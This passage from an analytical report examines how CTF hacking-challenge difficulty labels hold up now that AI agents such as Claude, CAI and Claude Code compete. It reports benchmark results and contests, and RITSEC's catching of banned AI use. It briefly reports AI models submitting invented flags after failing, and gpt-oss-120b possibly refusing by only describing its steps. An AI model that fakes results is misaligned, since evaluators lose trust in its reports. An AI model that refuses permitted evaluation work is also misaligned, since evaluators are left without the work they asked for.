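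Irregular's worked example is a ten-step operation modelled on APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scores 3.4, so every step is Easy. The operation as a whole scores 5.4, which is Medium, and planning accounts for 0.84 of that.

The same could happen to an Easy machine on Hack The Box. If an evaluator gave 3.0 to each of the three steps on Networked, the machine described earlier, the combined score would be 4.1, which is Medium even before any points for planning. A Hack The Box challenge with one technique at 3.0 would remain Easy, so the score would separate two kinds of task that share the label Easy. However, the result depends on how the evaluator divides the attack into steps and on Irregular's decision to add a fifth of the planning mark, a fraction it describes as its current best estimate.

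Irregular also warns that the combined score may be misleading and recommends looking at the separate marks. This complicates converting labels, because a conversion table needs a single number for each task.

In its own work, Irregular groups challenges by SOLVE score into five levels, from Strawman to Expert. It defines the lower four in almost the same words as Google DeepMind does. If Irregular published the range of scores for each level, outsiders could score a public CTF challenge and see which level it falls into.

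### Why a link needs something in common

Educational testing offers another way to link two scales, using results instead of judgement. If 60% of teams solved a task at one contest and 20% solved a task at another, the percentages alone don't show whether the second task was harder or its teams were weaker.

If the organisers gave the same task to both fields and the same share of teams solved it, the fields would be about equally strong, and the difference in difficulty between the other tasks would be real. Teams that enter both contests also allow a comparison, because a team that does worse at the second has probably met harder tasks there. Test-makers can also assign students to two tests at random, which makes the groups equally able on average, but CTF teams choose their own contests.

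CTF organisers rarely reuse tasks because players publish solutions within days. UMass CTF's 2026 contest had two divisions that shared tasks, so comparing their solve rates could show how much stronger one field was than the other. Separate contests can usually be linked in practice only through teams that entered both.

In the item response theory formula that Peters used, the chance of success depends only on the difference between a team's ability θ and a task's difficulty β. Adding 10 to every team's ability and every task's difficulty at a contest would leave all its results as likely as before, so each contest's scale has an arbitrary zero. If two contests share no teams or tasks, their results don't show how far apart the two zeros are.

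One shared team is enough to fix this offset. Imagine two contests, A and B, each with tasks of equal difficulty, which the organisers set at 0 on their own scale. A team solves 22 of 25 tasks at A and 7 of 26 at B. With the slope *a* set to 1, solving the formula for θ gives the logarithm of successes divided by failures:

- ability on A's scale: ln(22 / 3) = 1.99
- ability on B's scale: ln(7 / 19) = −1.00

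If the team was equally good both times, the tasks at B are 2.99 units harder, or about 3. That makes it possible to predict how teams that entered only one contest would have done at the other:

| Ability on A's scale | Chance of solving a task at A | Chance of solving a task at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

One team gives only a rough estimate. The standard error of the offset is √(1/22 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/19), or about 0.76, so the true offset could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 4.5. A team with an even chance at A could have anywhere from an 18% to a 1% chance at B. More shared teams would narrow the range, but the estimate would still be biased if they all tried less hard at B.

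The formula also fails when a team solves everything or nothing, because the logarithm becomes infinite. Such a result shows only that the team is well above or well below the level of the tasks.

### A chess rating for CTF teams

The programmer niklasb linked contests through shared teams by applying Glicko-2, a rating system designed for chess, to all the 2016 scoreboards on CTFtime. Each contest counts as a set of matches in which a team beats every team ranked below it and loses to every team ranked above it. The expected result of a match follows almost the same curve as in item response theory, with a rival's rating in place of a task's difficulty. A team rated 200 points above its rival should win about 76% of the time, or somewhat less if the rival's rating is uncertain.

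Unlike CTFtime's ranking, this system needs no event weights, because at any event, beating a strong team raises a rating more than beating a weak one. The average rating of the teams at a contest would therefore measure the field's strength better than CTFtime's weight, which depends on votes and is capped for new events.

The original system didn't suit CTF teams, which may send many players to one event and very few to the next. niklasb therefore suggested counting only the top 20 at each event, assuming those teams had tried to do well. Under this rule, a strong team isn't penalized for sending two people and finishing 60th, but the rule also leaves out teams that finished 60th despite trying their hardest, and so excludes some evidence of real weakness along with results caused by low effort.

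niklasb also recommended counting only 70% of any loss, so that a few bad events wouldn't ruin a team's rating. As niklasb points out, this makes ratings rise over time. If a team would normally gain 40 points at one event and lose 40 at the next, it now ends 12 points higher. Teams that play often could climb without improving, which would make the contests they enter look stronger.

Even a perfect version of this system would rate teams, not tasks. If the same 20 teams finished in the same order at an easy contest and a very hard one, their ratings would change in the same way. To find the difficulty of the tasks, someone would have to combine the ratings with records of which teams solved which tasks.

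### What Claude's results suggest

Claude's record comes closer to linking tasks, because Anthropic reported how many it solved. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) lists seven contests from the first half of 2025. Two were network defence contests for college teams, where Claude came 10th of 28 and 6th of 9. The other five were made up mostly of separate challenges:

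| Contest | Challenges solved | Place |
|---|---|---|
| picoCTF (March) | 32 of 41 (78%) | 297th of 10,460 |
| Hack The Box's AI vs Human (March) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF (April) | 0 | Not given |
| DEF CON qualifier (April) | 0 | Not given |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies (June) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 39th of about 180 |

By the share of challenges Claude solved, AI vs Human was the easiest competition, followed by picoCTF and then Airbnb's contest, with PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier tied as the hardest. About 3% of teams finished ahead of Claude at picoCTF, compared with 18% at AI vs Human and 21% at Airbnb's contest. This suggests that picoCTF had weaker opponents than AI vs Human, even though its challenges were harder for Claude.

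Some of these differences are too uncertain to rely on. On the item response theory scale, AI vs Human is estimated to be 1.7 units easier than picoCTF, with a standard error of 1.1. If Claude had failed three challenges at AI vs Human instead of one, the difference would have been only about 0.5 units. The 1.3-unit difference between picoCTF and Airbnb's contest has a standard error of 0.5, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

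The gap between picoCTF and the two contests where Claude solved nothing is by far the clearest. The organisers intended such a gap, since picoCTF is for students and the other two attract the best teams in the world. But Claude's zeros don't show how large the gap is or which of the two elite contests was harder. A competitor with a 14% chance of solving each of 20 challenges will still solve none of them about one time in 20. At PlaidCTF, about 70% of the human teams also solved nothing, so they couldn't link it to an easier contest any better than Claude could.

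### What CAI's results suggest

CAI, an AI hacking agent from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, entered five contests in 2025. Its developers describe them in Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*:

| Contest | Solved | Best place during the contest | Final place | Time CAI was active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box's AI vs Human | 19 of 20 (95%) | 6th | 21st of 163 | 3 hours |
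| Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse | 30 of 77 flags (39%) | 22nd | 859th of 8,129 | 3 hours |
| Dragos OT CTF (industrial systems) | 32 of 34 (94%) | 1st | 6th of over 1,200 | 24 hours |
| UWSP Pointer Overflow | 58 challenges (about 73%) | 14th | 21st of 635 | 24 hours |
| Neurogrid (AI teams only) | 41 of 45 flags (91%) | 1st | 1st of 155 | 43 hours |

CAI's 39% at Cyber Apocalypse was by far its lowest result of the five, mostly because the developers stopped it after three hours of a 72-hour competition. The result doesn't show that the tasks were hard. In those three hours, CAI captured more flags than it did in the same time at AI vs Human, where only 20 were available.

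CAI's rankings have the same problem. At Cyber Apocalypse, it dropped from 22nd to 859th while it was switched off. It finished sixth in the Dragos contest but did not compete in the second half. At Pointer Overflow, it joined on day 51 of 64. The developers note that it solved 44 challenges there in its first eight and a half hours, but nobody knows how quickly it would have solved the rest.

Comparing speed can mislead even when it seems a better basis because competitors' hours differ. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI reached 10,000 points at Dragos 37% faster than the top five human teams. That figure compares points per hour, and one much slower team pulls down the human average. Their figures also show that CAI's time to 10,000 points was 15.7% shorter than the human average, and that the fastest human team took ten minutes longer than CAI.

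### Can the two records be joined?

Claude and CAI both entered AI vs Human, so in principle that contest connects all the other events on the two lists. Each solved 19 of its 20 challenges. If this means they were equally able, Claude's 78% at picoCTF and CAI's 39% at Cyber Apocalypse can go on one scale, and Cyber Apocalypse is 1.7 units harder than picoCTF. But if CAI had continued and reached 60 of the 77 flags at Cyber Apocalypse, it would also have scored 78%, and there would be no difference between the two events.

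The link is also very weak. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that five of the eight AI teams solved 19 challenges, and none solved the last one. With nearly all the tasks solved, the contest couldn't show which AI system was stronger. Claude and CAI might have finished level even if they were far apart in ability. Debono similarly argues that in Jeopardy contests generally, once AI comes close to the maximum score, the remaining differences are largely due to luck.

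AI vs Human also covered only two categories, cryptography and reverse engineering. A competitor that is good at these and poor at binary exploitation would find AI vs Human easy and PlaidCTF hard, even if the average human team found their tasks equally difficult. In the example of contests A and B, this could explain the whole 3-unit offset if A had only cryptography tasks and B only binary exploitation tasks. Linking each category separately would avoid the problem, but a contest usually has just a few tasks in each, so the standard errors would be much larger.

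Published figures differ on how many teams took part. Hack The Box counts 403 human teams, about 150 of them active, while Anthropic puts the whole field at 161 and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put it at 163. Hack The Box ranks the best AI team 20th, which is in the top 5% of 403 teams but only the top 13% of about 160.

### The same name on a different competitor

A shared competitor is useful only if its ability stays the same, and neither Claude's nor CAI's did. At picoCTF, an Anthropic researcher began by copying challenges into a chat window. Claude made much faster progress once it could use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, so its 32 solves came from at least two setups. Anthropic doesn't state which version of Claude played in each contest. It released the Claude 4 models in May, between the DEF CON qualifier and Airbnb's contest, so a better model could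 explain part of Claude's better result in June.

After Pointer Overflow, CAI's developers improved its ability to recover from errors and run for long periods, and it then won Neurogrid. Its higher solve rate at Neurogrid could mean that the tasks were easier, that CAI had improved, or that it ran for longer.

Chance events can also change a team's place. At the AI vs Human competition, Claude started 32 minutes late because the researcher running it was moving house. Anthropic calculates that without the delay Claude would have come 22nd instead of 30th, and first among the AI teams. The delay didn't change how many challenges Claude solved, so when a scoreboard rewards speed, solve counts are safer than places for linking difficulty scales.

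Human teams' performance is no more stable. The Flat Network Society won corCTF and came 24th at ASIS a week later. An analyst who assumed the team was equally strong at both events would conclude that the ASIS field was vastly stronger. With dozens of shared teams, such chance variations would partly cancel out, but differences in effort would not, because many good teams save their best players for the same highly weighted events.

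### A fixed panel of AI models

Researchers can avoid most of these changes by choosing the competitors themselves and keeping them fixed. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test in which AI models look for bugs that crash a program, does this with a panel of three models. A challenge has a difficulty of 1 if all three models crashed the program and 5 if none did, with three levels in between. There are 33 challenges at level 1 and 13 at level 5. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* defines difficulty only relative to this panel, not as a property of the flaw. It describes a plan to calculate the difficulty of the challenges and the scores of the models together as the benchmark grows, much as item response theory does.

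An evaluator could run such a panel on tasks from picoCTF, CSAW and SekaiCTF, with the same tools and limits and several attempts at each task. The panel would need weak models as well as strong ones. A strong model would solve nearly all the picoCTF tasks, and a weak one would fail nearly all the SekaiCTF tasks, so neither model's results alone could measure the difference in difficulty between the two contests. The tasks would also have to be newer than the models' training data. The scale would describe difficulty for AI, which may differ from difficulty for people.

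The same experiment would test SOLVE. Evaluators could score the tasks without knowing which contest they came from, then check whether picoCTF and SekaiCTF tasks with the same score are equally hard for the panel. If the SekaiCTF tasks were consistently harder at the same score, SOLVE scores from different contests would need a correction before anyone could compare them.

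## Do the labels still hold when AI systems compete?

Difficulty labels are still a rough guide to how AI systems will do on a large set of tasks, but they are often wrong for a single task, partly because different things are hard for people and for AI systems. Also, human teams now use AI, so solve counts and first solve times from recent contests partly measure what AI can do, and a "hard" challenge from 2026 is no longer comparable with one from 2023.

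### People and AI agents on the same challenges

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI on 17 new challenges, whose solutions no model could have seen in training. Nine were Easy, six Medium and two Hard. Human teams had 24 hours to solve them at a university contest, and the published solve rates imply 43 teams. Twelve AI set-ups, each pairing one of four agent programs with one of three of Anthropic's Claude models, had up to three attempts at each challenge.

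These are the average solve rates by category:

| Category | Challenges | Human teams | AI set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 3 | 47% | 50% |
| Forensics | 4 | 33% | 44% |
| Reverse engineering | 3 | 20% | 17% |
| Web | 2 | 7% | 21% |
| Other (such as coding and hardware) | 5 | 17% | 28% |

Tang and colleagues report larger differences for some categories, such as 55.62 percentage points for "other", because they added up the gaps for individual challenges instead of averaging them. On average, the AI set-ups did better in every category except reverse engineering, but one challenge can decide the result for a category this small.

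The biggest gap between human and AI solve rates was on a challenge called O3, which 19 of the 43 human teams (44%) and 11 of the 12 AI set-ups (92%) solved. The difference is 47.5 points, but the paper gives it as 51.16, probably a copying error, since that is the human solve rate for a different challenge. C1, a cryptography challenge, was much easier for people. It had the second-highest human solve rate, at 63%, but only a third of the AI set-ups solved it, and six other challenges had higher AI solve rates.

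Despite these exceptions, the two orders of difficulty are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). Part of the agreement comes from five challenges that no AI set-up solved. No more than one human team solved any of them. Among the other twelve, the rank correlation is 0.67. Many of the human players also had an AI assistant running the same Claude models, which probably made the two orders more alike than if people had worked alone.

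The labels separated Easy challenges from the rest, but not Medium from Hard. On average, the AI set-ups solved 43% of the Easy challenges, 22% of the Medium ones and about the same share of the Hard ones. There were only two Hard challenges, however, too few to compare reliably with the Medium ones.

Results also varied greatly between agent programs running the same model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best program solved 12 challenges and the worst solved 3. The best one earned 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost about $95 to run. It failed one challenge mostly because its machine had no display. The challenge was to find the password for a program that opened a window, and the agent spent its whole budget trying to make the program run. It solved the challenge after a human expert stepped in three times, for example to suggest reading the code instead of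 running it. The challenge might have been easy for the agent on a different machine, and most people would never have noticed the obstacle.

### Does human solve time predict what AI can solve?

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for the 40 Cybench tasks by how long people took to solve them. Meta tested four models that anyone can download, including its own Code World Model, and allowed each of them ten attempts of 15 minutes per task. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

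| Model | Easy (14 tasks) | Medium (18 tasks) | Hard (8 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Code World Model | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Meta says the human labels do not always reflect how AI models perform, since Llama 4 Maverick and Code World Model had a higher success rate on Hard tasks than on Medium ones. The evidence is weak, because each model solved only one Hard task. Llama solved only one of the 26 tasks outside the Easy group, and a task picked at random from those 26 would have a 31% chance of being Hard. The gap between Easy and the rest is far more convincing, since together the models solved 54% of the Easy tasks and 8% of the others.

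Meta also noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes described how to approach a challenge without carrying out the steps, which may have been a mild form of refusal. A task can therefore look hard because an AI system refuses to do it.

Other evidence suggests that human difficulty predicts average AI performance. *BRIDGE* used AI results on Cybench to predict human solve times, and 92.3% of its predictions were between half and double the recorded first solve time. But the R² was only 0.45, so either a few estimates were far off or the tasks compared had fairly similar solve times. When researchers asked an AI model directly how long people would need, it consistently overestimated.

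The relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI may be weaker for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's software tasks. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI, but difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks would therefore be much easier for an AI system than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

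It is unclear whether hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch. The 11-minute limit in the original Cybench experiment falls within the range of the flat stretch in METR's data, but it is based on the fastest teams' solve times. A typical professional might have needed hours for an 11-minute task, which would put it outside that range.

Hack The Box's labels also put challenges in a sensible order for teams that use AI. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 AI-augmented teams with 958 human-only teams on the same 36 challenges at Neurogrid, its November 2025 contest. People supervised the AI agents, so this was not a test of AI working alone. The share of challenges solved fell from 42.6% for Very Easy to 20.1% for Easy among the AI-augmented teams, and from 19.1% to 5.9% among the human-only teams.

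The advantage of the AI-augmented teams varied by difficulty level. Their solve rate was on average 2.4 times that of the human-only teams on Very Easy challenges, 3.89 times on Medium ones and 2.97 times on Hard ones. Hack The Box interprets the drop at Hard as a limit on what AI can do. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-augmented team solved 32.

The overall solve rate was 3.2 times as high with AI, but that ratio depends heavily on which teams are counted. More than half of the human-only teams that tried a challenge solved nothing, compared with about a quarter of the AI-augmented teams. Among teams with at least one solve, the rate was 27% for AI-augmented teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of 1.7. Teams also chose their own group, so the AI-augmented ones may already have been more skilled or more committed. In the report, Hack The Box advises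 security managers to invest in training their staff to work with AI, and it sells its platform and training to those managers.

### How AI use changes the human record

When teams use AI, a challenge looks easier by every scoreboard measure. The first solve comes sooner, more teams succeed, and under dynamic scoring the points fall further. With the earlier example's CTFd settings, a challenge drops from 475 points to the minimum of 100 if AI help raises the number of solves from five to twenty.

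At BSidesSF, a San Francisco contest with mostly easy and medium challenges, only the winning team came close to solving everything in 2025, according to Include Security. In 2026, 16 teams did, and every challenge had at least 25 solves. With the example settings, every challenge would have ended at the minimum value, so the points would not have shown which were harder.

The Include Security employee who played in both years doesn't think the 2026 challenges were much easier, but estimates that the unaided performance that earned 5th place alone in 2025 would have earned about 75th in 2026. The top ten teams had automated the whole process with programs that watched for new challenges, started several AI agents on each one and submitted any flag that appeared. The winners ran different models in parallel, because some were quick at easy challenges and others were better at hard ones. A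 first solve time from this contest mainly shows how fast the best of these systems was.

Other competitions show the same shift. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid et al., 2026) reports that teams at DiceCTF 2026 credited AI agents with the first solves of several medium-difficulty challenges. As described earlier, picoCTF's hard challenges also had a much higher solve rate in 2026.

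Solve times had been falling for years before AI could do this. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* compares 423 Hack The Box machines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The table gives the median time until the first player gained full control:

| Label | March 2017 – November 2022 | November 2022 – October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 min | 29 min |
| Medium | 106 min | 73 min |
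| Hard | 261 min | 191 min |
| Insane | 927 min | 303 min |

The labels are still in the right order, but the solve times that go with them have changed. A first solve in 55 minutes used to be typical of an Easy machine and is now closer to the median for a Medium one. Anyone who uses solve times to compare machines from different years needs to correct for this change.

It is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to AI. Security Boulevard estimates that times fell by about 16% a year over the whole period. The midpoints of the two periods are a little over four years apart, so a steady decline at that rate would have cut the times by roughly half. Only the times for Insane machines fell by more than that. More players, better conventional tools and a growing stock of published solutions could all have contributed. The paper argues that AI fits the pattern best but acknowledges that the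 data show only when someone solved a machine, not how.

Hack The Box's yearly contest for companies shows a similar trend over a shorter period. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* gives these figures:

| Year | Median time of a solve, from the start of the event | Teams that solved everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26.1 hours | 2 |
| 2025 | 16.3 hours | 3 |
| 2026 | 13.8 hours | 15 |

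Hack The Box calls AI a leading accelerator but cautions that the challenges, their number and the competitors all changed between years. Four-fifths of the drop in solve time came between 2024 and 2025, whereas the number of teams that solved everything hardly rose until 2026.

Official AI accounts can explain only a small part of the change. In 2026, 54 teams had registered accounts for AI agents, and those accounts submitted 4.2% of all flags. They were much more common among the top 25 teams, 17 of which had at least one. These figures leave out players who asked an AI model for help and submitted the flag from their own account, a practice that is probably much more common than using a registered AI account. On a scoreboard that records only the account, these solves look the same as unaided ones.

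Labels that authors choose may be drifting in the other direction. Players from the former top team Organizers told Include Security that writing a hard challenge now means anticipating what the next AI model can do. An author with that aim will make a "hard" challenge harder than in 2023. A hard challenge from 2023 reused in a 2026 contest might therefore receive fewer points because so many teams would solve it, and its author might now call it medium.

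### What does "expert-level" mean if a novice can do it?

RAND, an American research organisation, gave the same hacking tasks first to people, some of whom had AI chatbots, and then to AI agents. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the first test, which AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, in which one step leads to the next. They ranged from novices to people with technical skills, some of whom had a security background. Half of the participants could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

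Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but the estimates were generally too uncertain to rule out chance.

A few months later, the tasks were no longer hard for anyone who could install the right AI agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, an agent that can run commands by itself, solved each of the same challenges in less than an hour using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The human participants had had eight hours. Running the agent on all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

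The second test did not include a new group of novices. Sperisen and colleagues infer that novices could do the same because the researchers' own instructions were so simple. In at least one case, an AI model saved time by building on progress that a different model had already made on the target. But the main result doesn't depend on exact times. The agent solved every one of these tasks, which nearly all of the human participants had failed to solve.

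An expertise tier becomes ambiguous when AI agents can do the work. AISI calls a task expert-level if a person would need about ten years of experience to do it. If an AI agent can do that task for a beginner, "expert" could describe either the person who would be needed without AI or the person needed now. The first meaning is more useful for testing AI, because under the second, a task would stop being expert-level as soon as an agent could solve it for a beginner, and no AI system could ever be good at expert tasks.

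The second meaning matters for judging risk because an attacker will use whatever tools are available. It is better stated separately, with a date, such as "in April 2026, a person without security training could complete this task with Claude Code in an hour". A later model can make that statement outdated without affecting the original tier.

Expertise in contests is also becoming a mix of CTF skill and skill with AI. At the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 64% of the participants who knew little about CTFs but had a lot of experience with AI earned intermediate to high scores. Of the three who knew CTFs well but had little experience with AI, two solved no more than one challenge. These groups were tiny, and the participants rated their own skills. Still, results from a contest that allows AI can't show how many years of security experience a task requires, since some people solve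 it by relying on their experience with AI instead.

### Bans and separate divisions

The most direct way to keep a human record is to ban AI, but this is difficult to enforce online. RITSEC CTF, a university contest, tried it in 2026. *ritsec 2026* (2026), an account by the organiser in charge of the challenges, explains how they caught people:

- **Timing:** Some challenges took a skilled person 20–30 minutes to understand but an AI model almost no time. A very fast solve led the organisers to look more closely at the team.
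- **Explanations:** The organisers asked suspicious teams how they had solved a challenge. People who had done it themselves usually explained it with enthusiasm, while others sent text that an AI had obviously written.
- **Invented flags:** AI models that fail to solve a challenge sometimes make up a plausible flag. Most disqualifications came from teams that submitted one of these.

The organisers disqualified more than 100 of about 800 teams. Only eight of the 36 participating teams from CTFtime's top 50 avoided disqualification. Because the organisers mainly checked the top of the scoreboard, other teams probably broke the rule undetected, so even this contest's solve counts probably include some AI solves. Removing the disqualified teams also removes most of the strongest competitors, which makes the challenges look harder than they would if a full field of unaided experts had competed.

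Separate divisions avoid some of these problems. KalmarCTF gave teams that declared little use of AI their own scoreboard, which carried no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie. If both divisions attempt the same challenges, each challenge gets a separate solve rate for each division. The rates are still not directly comparable, because stronger teams may prefer one division. Security Boulevard suggests a simpler option, which is to have players tick a box when they submit a flag if AI helped them. Some players would lie, but most platforms currently record nothing about AI use.

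In-person contests can enforce a ban on AI by watching the players. Debono recommends holding more of them, though a final with 50 people provides much less data than an online contest with thousands.

### Challenges designed against AI

Organisers can also try to write challenges that AI cannot solve. At the Insomni'hack contest, the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges using AI. Macaulay and colleagues describe the other three. One involved about eight gigabytes of data, too much for the team's tools. Another was a video game on a physical console, and the third required players to trick the organisers in person. None of these obstacles necessarily requires more security knowledge, so if organisers labelled such challenges hard because few teams solved them, the label would be a poor measure of how difficult the hacking was.

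Making a challenge resistant to AI can also make it worse for people. *The CTF scene is dead* argues that challenges designed to stop AI agents often involve guessing or needless complexity. Include Security heard from players that guessing challenges with few published examples are among the hardest for AI, but that people dislike them. Simply raising the difficulty may not work for long. Debono complains that a new model can appear the day before a contest and immediately solve a challenge that took months to write.

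Debono would rather replace the single flag with a contest between players. In one example, teams reverse-engineered a shooting game and wrote programs to win matches against each other. Such a contest can rank teams even if they all use AI, but it has no solve rate, so it doesn't produce a difficulty label for the task.

### Labels from before 2025

Evaluators can avoid most of the drift by using older challenges with their original labels and solve times. A label from 2022 doesn't change when teams start using AI in 2026, and every AI system tested against it is compared with the same human benchmark.

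Solutions to old challenges are public, so an AI model may have learned them in training or may find them through a web search. Changing the flag doesn't help if the model has learned the method. Evaluators can block web access during a test, but they usually can't check what was in the training data.

A 2025 cut-off also doesn't guarantee that the records are free of AI use. *The CTF scene is dead* reports that once GPT-4 became available in 2023, players could solve many medium challenges by pasting them into ChatGPT. Hard challenges were mostly unaffected at that time, so their records are more reliable than those of easier ones. Moving the cut-off back to 2022 would remove this problem but also give models more years of published solutions to learn from.

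AI models can't have seen the solutions to new challenges, but human players may use AI to solve them. To get reliable results for both models and humans, an evaluator would have to write new challenges, keep them private and pay people to attempt them under supervision without AI.
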